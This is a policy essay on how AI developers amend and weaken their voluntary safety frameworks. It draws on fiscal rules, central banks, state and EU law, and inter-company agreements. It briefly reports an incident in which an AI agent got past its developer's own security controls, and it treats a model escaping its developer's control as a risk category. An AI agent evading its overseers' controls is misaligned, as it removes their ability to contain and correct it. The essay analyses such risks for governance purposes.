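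Athey and colleagues also analyse discretion only in ordinary years. They leave aside opt-outs for rare and exotic events, saying everyone agrees these opt-outs are necessary. A first crossing of the most dangerous threshold could easily be one of these events, and then their cap offers little guidance on whether the developer should be able to opt out.

### When budget limits began to bind

Governments can set strict limits with a few exceptions and still loosen them when they begin to bind. In December 1985, the United States Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set yearly targets for the federal deficit and required the president to cut spending across the board if the forecast deficit was too high. The act allowed for suspension in a war or recession, but Congress raised the targets in September 1987, when neither was under way (Congressional Research Service, *Statutory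 Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002*, 2011).

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 ($ billion) | Target set in 1987 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 108 | 144 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 |
| 1992 | None | 28 |
| 1993 | None | 0 |

Two weeks later, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 1988 deficit would be $179.3 billion under existing policies. To meet the old target, Congress would have needed about $71 billion in spending cuts or new taxes, roughly 1.7 per cent of national output in 1985. The new target required about $35 billion. That month, Cashell (1987) had warned in *Gramm-Rudman-Hollings* that cutting the deficit by $36 billion a year, as the original law required, would slow growth in the short run and might cause a recession.

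New information explains part of the change. In May, the White House had said that weak revenue and higher spending would put the deficit $27 billion over the old target even under the president's proposed budget, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$135-Billion Budget Deficit Seen in Fiscal ‘88*. In 1986, the Supreme Court had also struck down the law's mechanism for automatic cuts, so Congress had to repair the law anyway. But the two forecasts, though not strictly comparable, suggest that well over half of the $71 billion gap came from savings that the president had proposed and Congress had not made. Congress had known when it passed the law that such savings would be hard to make.

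The new targets held only when meeting them required small cuts. For fiscal year 1990, the president ordered cuts of about $16 billion, which Congress soon reduced by law. GAO's *Budget Issues* (1991), a study by Congress's auditors, found that the cuts had little effect on five civilian agencies. For fiscal year 1991, the White House budget office forecast a deficit of $147.3 billion against a target of $64 billion. Congress replaced the system instead of cutting the affected defence programmes by 34.7 per cent and the other affected programmes by 31.6 per cent, as the target would have required.

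Politicians had also learned to comply on paper. The law used a forecast made in August, so a government could comply by selling assets or delaying payments until after that date, without changing its finances for long. The Los Angeles Times (1989) quoted Senator Ernest Hollings, one of the law's sponsors, as saying that Congress was using it "as a shield to hide behind". The deficit target for 1989 was $136 billion, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated the deficit at $152 billion.

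Yet the threat of automatic cuts helped bring about the 1990 agreement between Congress and the president to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years. Another sponsor, Phil Gramm, later said that forcing such a compromise had always been the law's purpose. Similarly, a developer's promise to pause could be useful even if the company eventually amended it, provided the prospect of a pause made the company build its safeguards sooner.

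The replacement rules were also better designed, because Congress had learned from the earlier ones. Congress now had to offset the cost of new laws that raised the deficit, but it no longer had to cut spending when a weak economy reduced tax revenue. It extended these rules twice, and they lasted until 2002. But that December, when the rules were about to trigger automatic cuts, Congress set the accumulated balances to zero to prevent them.

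European governments had a similar experience with the Stability and Growth Pact, which supports a deficit limit of 3 per cent of national output. France and Germany exceeded the limit, and complying would have meant raising taxes or cutting spending in weak economies. In November 2003, the EU's finance ministers suspended the procedure against them. King cites the suspension as an example of how hard it is to bind future collective decisions. The EU's Court of Justice annulled it in 2004, but the ministers still had the power to decide whether to impose penalties. In 2005, the governments revised the pact to allow more exceptions and longer deadlines.

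The revision had merits, since cutting spending in a slump can make the slump worse. But the governments had known about slumps when they wrote the pact, and they relaxed it only after two of the largest members had breached its limits. The ministers also had a reason to be lenient, because their own governments might need the same leniency later.

### What independent central banks show

Independent central banks are the best-known attempt to take a tempting decision away from politicians without replacing judgement with a fixed rule. Debelle and Fischer report that industrialised countries with more independent central banks had lower average inflation over ten-year periods, with no apparent loss of growth.

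Central bank independence may not have caused the low inflation that correlates with it, because a country whose people detest inflation may both create an independent bank and elect governments that avoid inflation. King cites a survey in which 90 per cent of Germans born before 1940 agreed that controlling inflation was one of the most important missions of economic policy, compared with 51 per cent of those born from 1950 onwards. The older group had grown up closer to the hyperinflation of 1923. One study that tried to correct for reverse causation found that independence was still associated with higher growth. However, the link between legal independence and low inflation disappeared when researchers included developing countries.

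Central bank independence did not obviously reduce the output lost in lowering inflation, either. If people trust a central bank's promise to lower inflation, they should adjust their wages and prices quickly, and fewer of them should lose their jobs. But in the early 1980s, Germany lost output worth about 3.6 per cent of a year's GDP for each percentage point by which inflation fell, while the United States, whose central bank had less of a reputation for strictness, lost about 1.8 per cent. Debelle and Fischer conclude that a central bank can be too independent.

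The same doubt about cause would apply to a developer with a powerful safety board. A good record might be due to the board, or to founders who cared enough about safety to create the board and would have acted carefully without it. A similar board at a company with less careful leaders might achieve little.

Debelle and Fischer propose that a government give its central bank a clear goal and hold it accountable, while the bank chooses how to reach the goal. New Zealand's central bank worked under a contract of this kind. Under a similar arrangement, someone other than an AI developer's managers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the managers would choose the tests and safeguards. The managers could then replace an ambiguous test, but they could not raise the limit on risk.

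Changing a test can also change the goal, as happened when Anthropic revised its test for a doubling in the speed of AI progress.

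## Rules of amendment a company could adopt

A company can limit its own freedom to amend its safety framework without waiting for a law, by writing the limits into the framework itself. It gives up least by doing so while the capability thresholds are still distant. Any such rule has to withstand competitive pressure. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* relays a February 2024 prediction by a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company that voluntary governance would work only for a time, because competitive pressure would take over near human-level AI.

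An amendment rule also has to separate weakenings from other changes, which can be difficult. *Silent Revision* gives an example in which a promise that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" (test attacks on the safeguards) became a statement that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The new sentence covers the same subject but requires nothing. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI added a footnote that ordinarily exempts adapted copies of a model from further safety measures if the original was below the High threshold. The list of twelve changes at the back of the framework omits this footnote.

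Under a simple test, an amendment would count as a weakening if it dropped a duty or permitted anything that the old text forbade. Mixed changes, such as Anthropic's rewritten threshold for novel weapons, would also count, as would moving a duty to a document that the company can change more easily.

### Notice before a weakening takes effect

Under a notice rule, a company publishes any change that weakens its commitments some months before the change takes effect, and follows the old version until then. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has such a rule. Anthropic is allowed to publish a new version on the day it takes effect, and OpenAI's framework sets no date for publishing changes.

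In the numerical example, the developer loses 25 by complying when a model reaches the threshold, 20 by amending the promise at that point and 10 by amending it earlier. A long enough notice period rules out amending at the threshold, because a weakening announced then would take effect too late. The developer has to decide beforehand, when it knows only the probability p that a model will reach the threshold before the safeguards are ready. It loses 10 by amending early but avoids an expected loss of 25p, so it keeps the promise unchanged if p is below 0.4.

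A notice period affects how much the developer knows when it decides whether to keep its promise. In the example, this matters more than the size of a loss, which is what most of the other devices change. In the case where a year of research moves p from 0.3 to either 0.6 or zero, suppose any crossing comes six months after the results. With three months' notice, the developer can wait for the results and, if p is 0.6, accept a loss of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 15. With nine months' notice, it has to decide while p is still 0.3, so it keeps the promise, which remains in force even if the research then goes badly.

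The notice period therefore has to be longer than how far ahead the company can foresee a threshold. A month, which is how long Anthropic gives the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment, would give outsiders time to object but would hardly hinder a company that saw a threshold coming a year ahead. A period that is too short acts like a heavier penalty at the crossing, which in the example makes the developer amend at a p of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

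Notice also gives the people who relied on the promise time to respond. Legislators could put a compulsory pause back into a bill. If the developer then lost 15 by amending early instead of 10, it would not amend until p passed 0.6.

A company could evade the rule by publishing a weakening long before it might need one and withdrawing it if the danger receded. If outsiders cared little about such announcements, so that each reduced the company's payoff by only 5, the company would gain by making one as soon as p passed 0.2.

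A developer could also give notice when it crosses the threshold and pause only until the notice runs out. Suppose the safeguards would take a year to build and the net loss of 25 from pausing builds up evenly over that year. A developer that gives six months' notice loses 12.5 during those months and 20 for amending, or 32.5 in all, so it does better to finish the pause. If the safeguards would take three years, it would lose 75 by finishing the pause and still only 32.5 by giving notice. A notice period alone would therefore not keep a developer from cutting short the longest pauses, and Karnofsky feared that Anthropic's old policy might require a pause of years.

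### A freeze after an early warning

A freeze would deal with those long pauses. Once an early-warning test suggested that a model was close to a threshold, the company could no longer weaken the duties attached to that threshold. No developer appears to have adopted this rule. Google DeepMind already sets alert thresholds, and OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, but both companies can still amend their commitments after the warning.

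In the example, the freeze removes both ways of amending, for 10 or for 20, from the moment of the warning. The developer can still amend before then if it sees p pass 0.4 first, so the test has to be sensitive. A warning at a p of 0.3 would prove unnecessary seven times in ten. That error rate would do a lot of harm if each warning triggered a pause. A needless freeze does much less, because the company keeps working and only loses the freedom to loosen one set of duties. The freeze should end when the company has met those duties or good evidence shows that the warning was false.

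The company could run its early-warning tests late or choose very hard ones. A freeze would also give it one more reason to conclude that no model had tripped them. Rewriting a test so that fewer models trip it would count as a weakening, but outsiders might never learn that a test was run late. Employees might find out. Anthropic, for example, has to show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, though until July 2026 it had to show the reports to all staff with ordinary clearance.

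### Making it harder to weaken than to strengthen

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, an amendment that strengthens the safety framework goes through the same procedure as one that weakens it. A company could instead let managers strengthen the framework on their own but require two-thirds of the board to approve weakening it. Anthropic comes closest to this by requiring more approval for one kind of argument that is convenient for the company. Both the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models.

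Extra scrutiny increases the developer's loss from amending at any date. If it added 6 to that loss, the developer would lose 16 by amending early and 26 by amending at the crossing. Complying at the crossing would lose it only 25, so it would comply there, and it would not amend early until p passed 0.64.

A company might evade the rule by bundling changes. Anthropic's version 3.4 made five. Among other things, it required the company to disclose when it had redacted something, let fewer staff see unredacted reports, and made the AI research threshold harder to meet. A board voting on the whole package could approve the changes that weaken the policy in order to get the improvement, which separate votes would prevent.

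The rule might also discourage managers from adding duties, since they couldn't easily remove them later. They could instead add a duty for a fixed period, with the end date in the text from the start. A fixed period would suit Amodei's 14-day wait before a new model helps with research, since he called the wait an experiment.

### Consent from people without a commercial stake

Even a two-thirds vote of the board leaves the decision to people responsible for the company's business. A body without that responsibility would weigh a pause differently. In the example, pausing costs the developer 40 in lost business and spares it 15 in harm. Suppose the pause also spares the public 30. A body that counted everything would compare the 40 in lost business with the 45 in avoided harm and refuse to weaken the commitment. If a rival were about to release an equally dangerous model, so that the pause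 spared everyone only 5 in total, the same body would consent to the change. Requiring its consent would therefore block amendments that are merely convenient for the company and allow some that are justified.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust looks like such a body. Fortune reported in October 2026 that its trustees cannot directly hold the company's stock and that it elects a majority of the board. Under the policy, the Trust can order an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. If a model has passed the AI research threshold, the Trust can also force a review if it judges that the public report leaves out too much.

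The Trust has only a right to be consulted on the policy's text, and Anthropic does not record the Trust's advice in the changelog.

Electing directors gives the Trust more influence than the policy suggests, but that influence works slowly. The Trust can choose different directors after a bad amendment, but by then the amendment is already in force. The Trust also seems to have gained this power late. *TIME* reported, citing Anthropic's general counsel, that the Trust would appoint three of five directors by November 2024. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the company's website still listed only four directors in 2025.

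Anthropic could change a few words of its policy so that amendments require the Trust's consent rather than consultation with it, but the board could reverse this change unless doing so also required the Trust's consent. A company that failed to get consent might reinterpret the policy instead, so the outside body would also need a say in disputes over what the policy means. Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, even the company's own Safety Advisory Group has no power to "filibuster" the leadership.

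### Conditions for rivals' conduct

A company can reduce what it may have to give up by stating in advance how its duties depend on what competitors do. Suppose it would lose only 25 in business, instead of 40, if every rival paused too. Its net loss from pausing then falls to 10. If the company promises to pause only in that situation, it loses less by keeping the promise than by amending it when it crosses the threshold, and it never gains by amending early. But this narrower promise protects the public in fewer situations, so it should earn the company less trust.

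Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written such conditions, and small differences in wording matter. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision containing this clause divided experts on AI safety and security. Anthropic's 2024 footnote was looser because it applied as soon as a rival was on track to pass a threshold. But according to GovAI, Anthropic also said that if it used the footnote, it would invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

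GovAI also notes that version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were careless. It now begins with looser ones and tightens them if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two rules might give the same result. When the company doesn't know what rivals are doing, the old rule requires it to pause, while the new one lets it continue. This will happen often, because Anthropic itself expects that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a condition applies.

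Under the new kind of condition, a company has to pause only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful, so it can avoid pausing by not looking very hard for that evidence. It would have more reason to look if it had to pause until it found evidence that they were careless. Someone else would still have to judge the evidence, because the company would want to find it.

### Safeguards built before they are due

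Early investment makes a duty easier to carry out, whereas the other devices make it harder to avoid. It also changes p directly, because a company whose safeguards already work has no need to pause.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution in May 2025, a step it had foreseen when it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's response to the July 2026 breach shows how much harder it is to add protections once a system is in use. OpenAI stopped the models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then had to review its research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

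Suppose an early investment of 4.5 would lower p from 0.3 to 0.1. A developer that intends to comply would reduce its expected loss at the crossing from 7.5 to 2.5, saving 5, so it invests. A developer that intends to amend at the crossing would reduce its expected loss from 6 to 2, saving only 4, so it does not invest. Rules that make amendment harder therefore give a company more reason to prepare, and preparing makes the promise easier to keep.

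GovAI suggested that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals. Outsiders could check this minimum fairly easily, but a company could meet it by relabelling ordinary security work, or spend the money on the wrong safeguards. More money also can't produce every safeguard in time. If nobody yet knows how to protect a model's weights from the most capable states, spending more on the problem may leave p almost unchanged.

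A safeguard that has already been built is harder to undo than a written commitment, although a company can still switch off one that is expensive to run. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against biological weapons at least as robust as they are now, while allowing the details to change, but its board could amend this promise like any other.

### Weakening at the last minute

Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, objected that Anthropic had loosened its security standard just before meeting it. His objection suggests the norm that a company should not substantially weaken a policy just as it is about to apply. Outsiders could hold a company to this norm even if it had no rules of amendment. People can press for a better policy only if they have time to read it and respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes the related point that the difficulty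 of telling adaptation from weakening may matter most near high-stakes release decisions.

The norm allows exceptions, because a reasonable company may sometimes need to make a late change. The company would then have to explain the timing of the change as well as its content. In May 2025, Anthropic explained why it thought the new standard was adequate, but not why it was changing the standard that week.

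The norm has to apply from the time a threshold crossing becomes likely, because objecting only to amendments made in the final days would encourage a company to amend a little sooner.

One objection to the norm, and to the stricter rules, is that they could delay help in an emergency. Suppose criminals are using a stolen model to shut down hospitals, and a developer's unreleased model could find and fix the vulnerabilities they are exploiting. Nobody would want the developer to wait six months. Yet emergencies are also when people most want to escape their commitments. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) mentions the great pressure on countries in a crisis to renege on agreements about sharing supplies. If a company could declare the emergency itself, it could avoid the rule whenever it wanted. Someone outside the company should have to agree, and the exception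 should expire automatically. OpenAI's framework has a fast-track procedure, but it is for reviewing a risk that suddenly grows.

Another objection is that a company learns most about a threshold when a model reaches it. Even an unbiased company will sometimes discover late that a rule is too strict, and to outsiders it will look just like a company making excuses. Anthropic's July 2026 revision may be such a case. The company had to decide whether its AI research threshold would be met if automation sped up progress while other things slowed it down, leaving the overall rate steady. It decided the threshold would not be met, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A notice rule would only have delayed this correction. The delay is a real loss if a useful model sits idle for six months because of a mistake that everyone can see.

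The most serious objection is that companies would make vaguer promises. Suppose a vague promise earns the developer trust worth 6 instead of 10, and lets it choose its own standard at the crossing for a loss of 8. At a p of 0.3, that promise is worth 6 − 2.4 = 3.6. The developer prefers a firm promise that it can amend at the crossing, which is worth 10 − 6 = 4. A notice rule lowers the value of the firm promise to 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so the developer switches to the vague one. It would stay with the firm promise only if the rule raised the value of people's trust from 10 to over 11.1. Outsiders would therefore have to reward promises that are hard to change, and a good rule would make vague promises less attractive.

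### A sample clause

The following clause combines several of these devices.

> A change weakens this policy if it permits anything the old text forbade or removes a duty. We will publish every weakening change, with our reasons, 180 days before it takes effect. Once a model triggers the early-warning test for a threshold, no change that weakens our duties for that threshold will take effect until we have met those duties. If a model may have crossed a threshold and this policy does not specify sufficient safeguards, we will stop developing it until an outside body with no financial interest in the company approves sufficient safeguards. That body may suspend these limits for up to 60 days if keeping them would endanger the public. These rules also apply to changes to this clause.

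Anthropic's change of 14 May 2025 would have counted as a weakening, because it no longer required protection against insiders whom the old standard covered, so it would not have taken effect until 10 November. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May, it would have had to protect the weights of Opus 4 from those insiders, hold the model back or ask the outside body for a suspension. The outside body would probably have refused, because Anthropic argued that the protection was unnecessary, not that it was dangerous.

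If amendments took effect 180 days after publication, Anthropic would have had to publish the insider exclusion by 23 November 2024 for it to be in force by 22 May 2025. It could have included the exclusion in version 2.0 of its policy, which revised the list of attackers less than six weeks before that deadline. Outsiders would then have had half a year to ask how many employees the exclusion covered and whether people working for Anthropic's computing suppliers counted as insiders. The promise to define the next safety level, which Anthropic dropped on 31 March 2025, would have stayed in force until 27 September.

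The clause could also have discouraged caution. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the stricter protections. If the old insider standard had still been in force, the company would have had a reason to declare the model safely below the threshold and release it with weaker protections.

OpenAI did not change its framework in August 2026, so the notice rule and the freeze would have had no effect. The clause's fourth sentence would have applied from 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical and had not written a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The framework used the word "halt", but OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new controls. Under the clause, OpenAI would have stopped all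 development of Astra that day and submitted the new controls for approval.

A complete stop would also have delayed safety research on Astra, which OpenAI prioritized when it moved work to more secure systems. The outside body could have let that research continue by suspending the limits, but a suspension that began on the first day would have had to end by 6 October. The body might have approved the controls by 28 August, when OpenAI restarted its largest run, or it might have taken months.

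The clause would have mattered more before August. A developer has little reason to write a standard in advance if choosing one at the crossing means a loss of 8, but it has good reason if a missing standard could mean a loss of 25. But OpenAI could have avoided the outside body by writing an undemanding standard in July, because the clause requires approval only where the policy specifies no standard. To prevent that, the outside body would also have to approve the first version of each standard.

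## Laws and agreements that take the decision out of one company's hands

The sample clause helps only if a company chooses to adopt it. A legislature could impose similar limits on every developer, and no company's board could repeal them. Rivals could also sign a binding agreement with one another, which would reduce what each loses by holding back.

### What the laws require when a framework changes

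California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it defines its capability thresholds and what it does when a model reaches one, and to comply with that framework. The developer chooses the thresholds and the responses, and the law sets no minimum level of strictness for them. If the developer makes a "material modification", which the statute does not define, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, as *Silent Revision* explains.

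Those 30 days begin when the company makes the change, so it can follow the new text before anyone outside has read it. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first announcement. If a developer weakened its framework on the day it found that it could not rule out a threshold crossing, and released the model 27 days later, it could lawfully wait until three days after the release to publish the weaker framework and its reasons for the change.

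The EU's code of practice works faster. A company that signs it must assess its framework at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. On Astra's timetable, the AI Office would have had the new text by 14 August, almost three weeks before the release. The code also commits companies to having a "state-of-the-art" framework and to going ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The AI Office could therefore object that a weakened framework no longer met the required standard. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the weaker text can be in force while the office considers it.

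New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027. Like California's law, they cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", November 2026), while California gives them 15 days. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law is known to make a company wait before it weakens its safety framework.

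Audits are an advance, but an auditor checks whether a company keeps its promises. A company that drops a promise in March 2028 will pass that part of an audit in June. Zhu warns that auditors who work only from the current text will treat every unnoticed change as the new baseline.

The EU can impose much larger fines than California. California's fines reach $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at the rate of revenue Mowshowitz reported for the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or about eleven days' revenue. California's law also penalises a company only for breaking its framework, not for weakening it, provided the company publishes the change properly.

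Companies also have some choice about which promises carry legal weight. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each keep a separate document for regulators. In February 2026, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from the Responsible Scaling Policy to its compliance document, but did not connect the two when it explained the new policy. The compliance document had gone through four versions by July 2026. Anthropic has removed the first three from its website, so readers cannot check its published list of changes against the earlier texts.

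California and the EU require a company to explain any weakening of its safety commitments, but neither requires it to delay the change. In California, the public may not see the explanation until after the company has acted on the change.

### A duty to list every change

*Silent Revision* proposes that the law require companies to list every material change to their commitments and state whether each change makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form readers can check against the text. Under the present rules, a company can say it has made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive without identifying which ones.

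A marked-up copy would largely meet the new duty. Zhu tested this on Anthropic's April 2026 revision, which materially changed five of 61 commitments. The marked-up copy showed all five changes, while the two summaries Anthropic published with it omitted two. Anthropic often publishes marked-up copies, but did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

The duty would make it much harder for companies to weaken their commitments quietly, which matters because they report weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. Enforcing it in Europe would also take little extra work, since the AI Office already receives every new version and could compare them itself.

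In the numerical example, more publicity would increase the developer's loss from amending. If it added 4 to the loss at either date, the developer would lose 14 by amending early and 24 by amending at the crossing. This would be a small improvement, because the developer would then amend early once p, the probability of a crossing before the safeguards are ready, passed 0.58 instead of 0.5.

A company could also comply in form only. Zhu notes that an important change may be hard to find among dozens of trivial edits in a marked-up copy, and that Anthropic's copy did not make clear whether two of the five changes strengthened or weakened its commitments. The company would still decide which changes were material, at least until a regulator disagreed.

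The larger limitation is that a complete list of changes would have made little difference in the best-known cases of weakened commitments, because they did not depend on secrecy. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause and published a marked-up copy of its May 2025 change. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex involved no change to its framework.

A legislature could go further and require notice before a weakening takes effect. As with a company's own notice rule, the notice period has to be longer than how far ahead the company can foresee crossing a threshold. Moving California's 30 days from after the change to before it would do little, because a developer on Astra's timetable could wait three more days and release the model under the weaker rules. Putting the notice rule in a statute would prevent the company from repealing it first.

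### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen Senate Bill 53, which it had once opposed. OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). The July breach at Hugging Face had not triggered the law's rules on disclosure or enforcement, and OpenAI had revealed it voluntarily.

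OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and protect their systems against such incidents throughout development. But OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

The July breach would probably meet this definition. The incident of 20 September probably would not, because the agent got past OpenAI's own controls rather than another organisation's. The definition also would not cover a model that broke into its developer's systems and went no further, although such a break-in may be the best warning of a worse incident.

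The request would turn some of OpenAI's new practices into legal duties that its leadership could not withdraw on its own. One would expect such a request from a company that understood its own time inconsistency. However, OpenAI had already begun to pay for much of this monitoring, so a law would add less to its expenses than to those of a rival that had not. The request also did not cover amendments to frameworks, so OpenAI would still have been free to rewrite its own.

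### What changes if rivals hold back too

If an agreement in the numerical example makes the developer's rivals pause too, customers have no newer model to move to, and a pause costs the developer 20 in lost business instead of 40. The net cost of complying falls from 25 to 5, which is less than the 10 or 20 the developer would lose by amending its commitment. It therefore keeps its promise however likely it becomes that the threshold will be crossed.

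This depends on whether the company expects its rivals to comply. If it has to commit to the pause before it knows whether they will, and the chance that they will break the agreement is q, its expected net loss is 5 + 20q.

| Chance that rivals break the agreement | Expected net cost of pausing | What the developer does at the crossing | When it amends early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Pauses | Never |
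| 0.25 | 10 | Pauses | Never |
| 0.5 | 15 | Pauses | p above 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 21 | Amends | p above 0.5 |
| 1 | 25 | Amends | p above 0.5 |

An agreement can therefore work even among companies that somewhat distrust one another. In the example, no company has a reason to leave early, even with a one-in-four chance of being cheated. Letting outsiders inspect what companies have built internally helps by lowering q. Fudenberg and Koh reached a similar conclusion about firms that can hide their progress.

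The members may still want to loosen the agreement together. If the safeguards took so long to build that even a shared pause left each member 30 worse off overall, every member would prefer to amend the agreement, and each would be less embarrassed because the others were doing the same. European finance ministers excused France and Germany from their shared deficit rules in a similar way. An agreement among developers therefore needs its own rule for amendments, preferably one that gives a non-developer a say.

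### OpenAI's shared checks

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose a limit, raised in steps, on how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes it as an agreement among the developers themselves. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first check would be of how well people can monitor a model.

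OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and says that its own pauses in training and testing put it at a competitive disadvantage. Under shared rules, each company would know what its rivals had to do.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI has published how its own scores have changed over time to help establish a common measure.

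A perplexity limit leaves less room for argument than "a substantial acceleration", and a developer could measure perplexity early in training. But companies would have to use the same test text and count words in the same way. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while building a more dangerous system. That is a good reason to add other tests, although each one brings back some of the judgment that the limit was meant to remove.

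*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal sets neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass the monitoring check. It adds that an agreement would also have to name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. OpenAI likewise left its own Critical standard unwritten. If the developers agreed on checks now and postponed the details, they would all have to choose a standard just when they wanted to release a model.

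Altman also wrote that the limit can rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people become more capable, in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). This is sensible, since a permanent limit would eventually forbid something harmless. But confidence can also grow because a company badly wants to proceed, so much depends on who decides that confidence is high enough to raise the limit.

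OpenAI had already called for common measurements and common ways of reporting incidents in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September. That document also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, so shared standards would have to restrain work that OpenAI itself has made a priority. In *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, The Information expected the company to learn how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every leading developer to agree on how.

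### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his proposals on the same day. He wants legislation, which would bind companies that refused to sign an agreement. He names five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit, the most specific of the proposals, would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days, a difference Parekh (2026) also notes in *AI*. Over the six generations of models in Häggström's example, the legal waits would total 12 to 18 months,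 compared with 12 weeks under Anthropic's own rule.

The difference could mean that Anthropic would accept a longer wait if its rivals had to wait too, which would make this a collective action problem. It could also mean that Anthropic will make only small sacrifices on its own. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until a law passes. After that, if the wait became burdensome, a company that sincerely wanted it would defend the law, while one that did not would lobby for exceptions.

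Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That is another if-then commitment, but it includes no test and leaves the judgment to the company.

Before turning to legislation, Amodei relied on what he calls a race to the top. When recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and he writes that those companies then almost always took more interest in the practice. This kind of imitation requires no agreement, but it can also weaken commitments. After one developer adds a clause about rivals' conduct or drops a promise to pause, its competitors find it easier to do the same.

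### Regulatory capture and cartels

Critics suspect that the companies want rules that suit them. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation for its own benefit. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want to strengthen their market position and keep out competitors. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks regulation is necessary but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were not well received outside his company.

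The charge that regulation favours large companies fits some of the proposals better than others. If audits and risk assessments cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but 4 per cent for a company with revenue of $500 million. Such rules favour large companies unless the law exempts smaller ones. A mandatory wait before a frontier model helps build its successor would instead slow the leaders first and give others time to catch up.

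An earlier draft bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and Politico published in October, gives the critics stronger evidence. According to *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

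Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and the evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, partly because it would make a dangerous model easier to block.

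The draft would have left a developer most of its discretion near a threshold. A model can reach a capability threshold without posing an imminent risk that a court would recognise, because thresholds are meant to give warning before a risk becomes imminent. Amodei's November proposal to let a government block training or releases appears stronger, but it is an outline, and how often a government could use that power would depend on the conditions attached to it.

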